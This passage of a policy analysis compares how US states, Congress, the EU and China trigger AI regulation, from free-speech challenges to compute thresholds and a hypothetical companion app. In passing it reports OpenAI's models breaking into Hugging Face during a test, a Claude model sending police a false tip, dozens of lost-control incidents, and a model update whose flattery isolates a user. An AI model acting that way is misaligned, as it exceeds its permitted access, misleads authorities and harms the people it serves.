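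Masnick and Gellis, who write for Techdirt, had warned that the Texas ruling would not stay limited to pornography, and they blame the Ohio decision on a moral panic. The Texas case concerned sexual material that is obscene for minors, which they have no right to see, but minors do have a right to most of what a homework assistant tells them. A court could therefore approve age checks for sexual roleplay but not for ordinary conversation. New York may soon learn whether its age checks are lawful, because its chatbot law borrows methods from the state's SAFE for Kids Act, which NetChoice is suing to block (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*).

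### Are safety frameworks compelled speech?

California's SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety frameworks, so a company could challenge it as compelled speech. Two 2024 rulings from the federal appeals court that covers California would support that argument. The court found that the state probably couldn't make social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and misinformation, and it blocked a requirement that online businesses assess the risk of children seeing harmful content. In both cases, the state was requiring companies to give opinions about lawful speech.

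A frontier developer's report mostly covers matters such as how the company guards a model against theft and whether the model can carry out a cyberattack. That is closer to an engineering report, and the leading developers had published similar frameworks before any law required it. The risk assessments are more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge, because a company has to judge how likely its model is to contribute to a catastrophe, and experts disagree about that. A court could rule on each requirement separately, striking down the public risk summary but upholding the requirement to report incidents confidentially to the state.

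### Is building a model a form of expression?

A developer could also argue that training a model is itself expression. xAI made this argument in April 2026 when it sued over a Colorado law requiring developers of "high-risk" AI to take reasonable care against discrimination. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* lists free speech among the main grounds for the suit. xAI says the law would make its chatbot Grok promote the state's views, particularly on racial justice, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*. The law firm expects the case to test whether a developer's design and tuning choices are protected.

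Colorado's law depends on how people use a system, not on its capability, but the free-speech argument against it partly applies to capability laws too. Deciding what Grok should say about race resembles editing a magazine, while running 10^26 arithmetic operations does not. A compute threshold applies equally to a model trained on poetry and one trained on propaganda. Because the threshold doesn't depend on the message, a court would probably apply a less demanding test than strict scrutiny, if it found that the law restricted speech at all. A capability law aimed at persuasion would lose this advantage, because testers would have to examine what the model says and whom it convinces.

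Publishing a model's parameters is a closer case. In 2000, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The next year, another federal appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the code did and not what it expressed. People generally don't read a list of 400 billion parameters for its ideas, though researchers do study them, so a narrow limit on releasing a demonstrably dangerous model would have a reasonable chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge.

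### Can one state regulate models built in another?

The Constitution limits how far a state can burden commerce outside its borders. xAI's suit against Colorado also raises this limit, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations* (2026). In a press release supporting the suit, NetChoice accuses Colorado of "extraterritorial regulation".

In the leading precedent, from 2023, the US Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers raise nearly all of those pigs in other states. The Court rejected the idea that a state law is invalid merely because it changes how people do business elsewhere. By the same reasoning, New York can probably set conditions for frontier models offered to New Yorkers.

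Developers might reply that a farmer can raise some pigs for California and others for Texas, while a company usually trains one model for everyone. This difference would matter if two states required incompatible training methods, but it matters less for rules on publishing frameworks and reporting incidents, especially since New York copied much of California's language.

On September 28, 2026, Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). The attorney general argues that OpenAI can't properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT*). Because OpenAI is based in San Francisco, an order on development would let a Florida judge control work done in California. An order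 on what the company offers to minors in Florida would be much easier to defend.

### Washington's attempts to override the states

Congress tried to displace state AI laws through a moratorium in a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened in the order to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous.

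An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. This one asked officials to draft a bill that would, and told them to exempt lawful state rules on child safety but not laws on frontier models. The exemption doesn't guarantee that a child-safety law will be safe in court. The Justice Department sided with xAI against Minnesota's nudification ban, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026), even though Minnesota says it passed the ban partly to combat child sexual abuse material.

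The bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would override state laws "related to AI development" for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). That phrase describes SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois well, but it describes a rule about what a chatbot may say to a child less well. A company might still have to retrain its model to obey such a rule, and could call that development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports one safety group's complaint that the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

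Overriding state AI laws would not necessarily leave AI unregulated. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would also override state AI laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Such a law would be much stricter than SB 53, which lets a company release whatever its own framework permits. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, an analysis of November's midterm elections, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard has become possible.

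### Europe and China

European law also protects free expression, but it lets governments restrict expression where necessary and proportionate, so a labelling duty faces a much less demanding test than strict scrutiny. The EU has also settled much of the pre-emption question that Congress is still debating. The AI Act generally prevents member states from restricting the development, sale or use of AI systems unless the act allows it. Denmark is pursuing deepfakes through its copyright statute, which regulates imitations of people rather than AI systems as such.

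China's constitution mentions freedom of speech, but its courts don't strike down laws for violating it. The central government can require labels, ban virtual partners for minors and tell AI companies what their models may say about politics, without facing a free-speech lawsuit like the one Kohls brought in California. This makes Chinese rules more secure, though partly because people have no way to contest the bad ones.

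### Which approach is more exposed?

Presentation laws are more vulnerable to legal challenge in American courts than compute-based laws. Judges have struck down two of California's and suspended one of Minnesota's, while no comparable ruling has gone against a compute-based law. There is reason to expect this difference to last, because officials often have to examine what a picture shows or what a chatbot said to decide whether a presentation law applies, which raises First Amendment questions. They can apply a compute-based law by counting arithmetic operations, without examining any content.

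The difference is probably smaller than it looks from the court record, because nobody seems to have challenged the frontier laws. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and requires little that large developers weren't already doing, so they have had little reason to sue. They would have more reason if California adopted its advisers' proposal for emergency shutdown powers. The presentation laws that lost in court were also among the most ambitious, and requiring a simple AI notice is still one of the legally safest rules a state can write.

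In Congress the positions are reversed. A senator can defend a vote to override SB 53 by saying that national security is a federal job, but would find it much harder to defend a vote to override a state law that stops chatbots from encouraging children to kill themselves.

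## Can other triggers, or combinations, close the gaps?

A law on AI can also apply because of what somebody uses a system to decide, which company builds it, how many people use it, or what a laboratory is doing with its computers. Each of these triggers covers some cases that presentation and capability laws miss, but none covers them all, and legislators have begun to combine triggers.

### Laws on particular decisions

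A use-based law applies when somebody uses software for a particular purpose. Colorado's 2026 statute works this way for decisions such as hiring and credit. Bommasani and colleagues describe an earlier Colorado act as putting a duty of care on both the developers of AI systems and the companies that use them.

This trigger works well for Derek Mobley's complaint about hiring software. It can cover a scoring formula far too small to meet any compute threshold, and software the applicant never sees. An employer also knows that it is hiring, so it has fair warning that the law may apply.

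The hard part is deciding when software has helped to make a decision. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) criticize HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and users of AI to write risk-management plans and impact assessments whenever a system could materially affect someone's access to a job, a loan or another important service. The bill counted small choices along the way as decisions, so an employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Their example is a small business, which they say the bill would have exempted, but a larger employer would have had the same problem.

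A narrower law could cover only software that scores, ranks or rejects applicants. Employers might then argue that their software only makes recommendations, even if a manager approves 300 of them an hour without opening an application.

Use-based laws also miss dangers that don't depend on any customer's use. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own test. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that customers can rarely detect a dangerous tendency that a model acquired in training, and that they may be the first people harmed by it.

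### Laws on the whole company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate the developer. Their sample clause covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems.

Spending is a better trigger than revenue in some cases. It covers a startup that has raised billions from investors but has few sales, and it exempts a bank that earns billions but trains only one modest model.

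A company-based law can also cover risks that don't belong to any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, none of them above a compute threshold. Regulators would also less often need to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest the company could report regularly on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in whatever it is training or using.

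But the trigger determines only who has duties. A company-based law with SB 53's definition of an incident would still have let OpenAI keep quiet about Hugging Face.

A developer could try to stay under the $1 billion threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that bank regulators already have tests for companies under common control, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few frontier firms. Their reply is convincing for a laboratory in San Francisco, but a regulator would find it harder to check the accounts of one in Hangzhou.

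Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the objection that cheap models well behind the frontier may one day help people make biological weapons. A spending threshold would miss the firms that build such models, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. Bommasani and colleagues advise against generic company-level thresholds, citing DeepSeek as a small company with an influential model. They also object that such thresholds cover large companies that are only experimenting with AI. Counting only AI spending mostly avoids this second problem.

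### Laws on popular services

China's rules on humanlike AI include a trigger based on user numbers. According to the translation by Geopolitechs, a company must carry out a security assessment and send it to the provincial regulator once its service has more than a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. A company must also do an assessment when it launches a humanlike service or makes a major technical change to one, so a growing company that crosses the user threshold has to reassess a service it has already assessed.

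The assessment covers the users' ages, how long they spend on the service and how the company handles emergencies. App stores must verify that the service has met the assessment requirement and must refuse or remove apps that break the rules.

User numbers matter because a rare problem affects many people on a large service. At the rate OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, 0.15%, a service with 100,000 weekly users would have 150 people whose conversations showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent:

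100,000 × 0.0015 = 150

A companion app may attract a lonelier public than ChatGPT does, so the real number could be higher.

The number of users is a poor guide to how dangerous a system is. Four hundred scammers with a voice cloner can do more harm than a million people with a recipe chatbot. User numbers are also known only after release, and nobody can reliably count the people who run an open model on their own computers.

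### Laws on what a laboratory is doing

An activity-based law applies when a company does a particular kind of work, even if no product comes of it. On December 7, 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, with Attorney General Rob Bonta as a sponsor. Its target is recursive self-improvement. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would:

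- cap the share of a company's computing power that can go to this work;
- make the company wait before using a new model internally to train others;
- require monthly public reports on how much computing power goes to safety and how much to new abilities, with independent evaluators checking them.

The state's emergency services office would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter. Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories, but he didn't name them.

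CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* describes these restrictions as "speed limits", but unlike an ordinary speed limit, the cap is a percentage. If the state set it at 20%, a laboratory with 100,000 chips could use 20,000 of them for self-improvement. If the laboratory bought another 100,000 chips, it could use 40,000 and double its pace without exceeding the limit, unless the state lowered the percentage at the next quarterly review.

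Computing power may also be a weak proxy here, because a model might need only a tiny fraction of the laboratory's chips to discover a better training method. Someone also has to decide which work counts. A model that designs and trains its own successor surely does, but it is less clear whether the work counts when an engineer only asks a model to fix a bug in the training code or write practice problems for the next model.

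Legislators have proposed very different consequences for AI self-improvement. A federal bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have government evaluators track it and let them ask developers how much work their AI completes without human review, according to Rep. Whitesides's office. Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that Representative Ro Khanna plans to ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes a temporary moratorium. A vague definition does little damage in a law used only to gather information, but engineers who could face criminal penalties would want to know exactly what it covers.

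### Joining triggers with "and" or "or"

A legislature that combines two triggers has to choose whether a company must meet both or only one. California's heaviest duties on frontier developers apply only to those that reach both 10^26 operations in training and $500 million in revenue. Requiring both spares more of the harmless companies, but a developer escapes those duties if it fails either test. The EU puts a model in its strictest class if its training compute is high enough or if the European Commission designates it. Accepting either trigger catches more of the dangerous models and probably more of the harmless ones.

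A proposed California ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, uses a longer list of triggers. Its measures of size include a valuation above $10 billion, more than 500 employees working on AI, and training compute above 10^26 operations. It separately requires the company to have AI systems with frontier capabilities, which would leave out a carmaker with a big AI department but no advanced model. But this requirement also gives a company near the boundary a reason to test its models badly.

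Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a simpler combination. The law would cover any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and the company's duties would then extend to everything it does. This would fix a weakness in SB 53, which covers only incidents involving models above the threshold. If Anthropic had trained even one such model, its duties would cover its smaller models too. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this a possible intermediate step, since it still relies on counting operations to decide who is covered.

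### Connecticut's capability test for chatbots

Connecticut's chatbot law contains a capability test but is otherwise a presentation law. Most other states with such laws require companies to take reasonable measures against specified harms to minors. Tobey and colleagues report that Connecticut forbids companies to offer minors a companion bot if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the bot "is capable of" any harmful interaction on the law's list. That list is longer than other states' lists and includes offering mental health services, with narrow exceptions.

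This differs from the capability tests in frontier laws because it applies to the finished bot. A company can rent a model that is able to act as a therapist, add filters that stop it from doing so, and argue that the bot isn't capable of offering therapy. The duty falls on the company that offers the bot, even if another company trained the model. The model's developer has the same duty only if it also offers a bot.

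The trouble is that "capable of" could describe almost any modern chatbot, because a persistent teenager can sometimes get past the filters. Suppose a bot gives a forbidden answer in one conversation out of 10,000. A company that tests it with 1,000 conversations will find nothing about nine times in ten:

(1 − 0.0001)^1,000 ≈ 0.90

If minors then have 200,000 conversations with the bot, about 20 will go wrong. A strict judge could say the company should have foreseen this, since everyone knows filters fail. On that reading, the law comes close to banning chatbots for minors. A lenient judge might ask whether the company had a specific reason to expect the failure, and the law would then work much like the "reasonable measures" rules elsewhere.

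The word "foreseeable" does remove one incentive to avoid testing. It probably covers what a careful company would have discovered, so a company that refused to test couldn't plead ignorance.

### Two layers in Europe

The EU AI Act has both kinds of trigger, in Article 50 and in the systemic-risk rules, and neither depends on the other. Only Article 50 applies when a chatbot runs on a small model, but the systemic-risk rules also apply when it runs on a leading model.

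The duties often fall on different companies. Under the Act, a company that sells a chatbot built on someone else's model is the chatbot's "provider", not a "deployer", even though most people would say it is deploying the model. As the provider, it must tell users that they are dealing with AI.

Besides managing systemic risks, the model's developer must give companies that build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do and meet their own duties. This requirement connects the two layers, since the chatbot company can't see how the developer trained the model. A company such as OpenAI, which makes both a model and a chatbot, has both sets of duties.

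### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. The accord is a voluntary, company-based scheme in which signing triggers coverage. It provides for four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and board scrutiny, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

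The companies have since agreed to a December 31 deadline for hiring external auditors and to January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Reuters gives January 31 as the deadline for the minimum standards, so the auditors should be in place about a month before the standards they will presumably check.

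Because the accord covers companies, it avoids arguments about how many operations went into training a particular model, and it could cover the small Claude model that sent police a false tip. But it doesn't bind companies that haven't signed, such as Microsoft or any Chinese developer, and a company that has signed can leave or do the minimum. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms partly as "police yourselves". *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, says each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. It is at least easier to check whether a company has kept a promise to hire auditors than whether it has been careful.

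The White House is considering whether to make the accord binding. It could do so through a self-regulatory organization, like the bodies that write and enforce rules for American stockbrokers. Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, reports that the executive branch is considering one for AI. All frontier developers would have to follow its rules, and could appeal its decisions to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. Critics fear that the industry would capture the organization, or that its rules would be stifling. The organization would also need a definition of a frontier developer, which the accord's list of signatories doesn't provide.

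### A companion app on someone else's model

Suppose that in late 2027 a ten-person company sells Juno, a companion app with a human name, a voice and a long memory. Juno runs on a leading model rented from a large developer, which trained it using 2 × 10^26 operations. The app has 150,000 monthly users in the United States and the EU.

| Duty | Juno's company | The model's developer |
|---|---|---|
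| Tell Juno's users that it is AI | Yes, in the EU and twelve states | No |
| Have a procedure for talk of suicide | Yes, in twelve states | No |
| Keep Juno from minors if it is foreseeably capable of listed harms | Yes, in Connecticut | No |
| Explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it | No | Yes, in the EU |
| Plan for catastrophic or systemic risks | No | Yes, in the EU, California and New York |
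| Report serious incidents under the frontier laws | No | Yes, in the EU, California and New York |

The layers work fairly well for a 15-year-old in Connecticut. Juno's company has to find out what the bot might do to her, and the information the developer prepares for Europe would help it do so.

Now suppose the developer replaces the model with a newer version that is better at most tasks but agrees with people more readily. A 40-year-old man in Ohio has been telling Juno about quarrels with his friends. The new version keeps assuring him that he is right and they are against him, and over three months he stops seeing them. He knows Juno is an AI. He never mentions suicide, so the crisis procedure never starts.

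Ohio isn't one of the twelve states, but moving him to California wouldn't help much, because the stricter rules there protect children. New York's second chatbot law, signed in October 2026, bans features that encourage isolation, but only for minors. The developer has tested its model for weapons and cyberattack risks, but one man's isolation is far too small a harm to count as a catastrophe. The EU comes closer to covering his case, because a developer that follows the code of practice must assess harmful manipulation. But that assessment covers large-scale risks from the model and might not include months of conversation with Juno's persona.

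Most of the alternative triggers don't help him either. Juno makes no decisions about jobs or loans, so a law on those decisions wouldn't cover it. A law on companies that spend $1 billion would cover the developer but not the ten-person firm, and might not require tests for this kind of harm. A cap on self-improvement wouldn't apply to Juno. China's rules would help more, because Juno has enough monthly users to need a security assessment there, which would examine how long people use it. For users of any age, those rules also forbid "excessively catering to users" and harming their real relationships.

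Information is also a problem. Juno's company can see the man's conversations but can't retrain the model, and the developer, which can, may never hear about him. Ten other apps that use the same model may have customers like him, and each company may think its own case is a fluke.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend a reporting system that could help, modelled partly on those for aircraft and vaccines. Developers would have to report specified harms, users could report them voluntarily, and the government would share what it learned with agencies that have relevant expertise. The list of harms would start short, because broad criteria have buried useful reports in other fields. For Juno, the system would also need to require the app company to tell the developer, and the developer to warn other app companies.

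Companies can easily neglect reporting duties, and Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance even with mandatory reporting of vaccine reactions. But without reporting duties, regulators may learn very little. According to Focal News, Bonta says that after the Hugging Face break-in became public, OpenAI acknowledged 79 other incidents involving lost control of models or access to outside networks.

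### Is layering worth the cost?

Each added layer of regulation means more legal work and a greater chance that rules contradict each other. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that states may count training compute differently, so a model could be covered in one state but not another. They also worry that heavy duties on users would discourage companies from adopting AI at all. The cost is worst for small firms. If Juno's company paid $20,000 for legal advice on each of the twelve state laws and on the EU's, the bill would be $260,000, which might equal two of its ten salaries but would be negligible for OpenAI.

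One trigger is not enough. Bommasani and colleagues agree with earlier researchers that a single threshold is inadequate because different systems create different risks. The layers of regulation also tend to fall on different companies. No duty in the table falls on both Juno's small company and its supplier, so repealing the frontier laws would save Juno's company almost nothing.

Most of Juno's expense comes from having twelve versions of one layer. States could reduce it by sharing a definition of a companion chatbot, much as New York and Illinois adopted nearly the same definition of a frontier model as California. They could also reserve the most expensive duties for services with many users, though a small app can still hurt its users.

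A better objection is that it may be unclear who must act. Suppose Juno's company fine-tunes the model on its own customers' favourite conversations, which makes it so agreeable. In the EU, the company would take on a model developer's duties only if its fine-tuning used a third of the original training compute, here about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, and it would use far less. The developer could say that it never made the change, and Juno's company could say that it isn't a model developer. A law could prevent this by requiring whoever last changed a behaviour to test it, regardless of how much computing power the change took.
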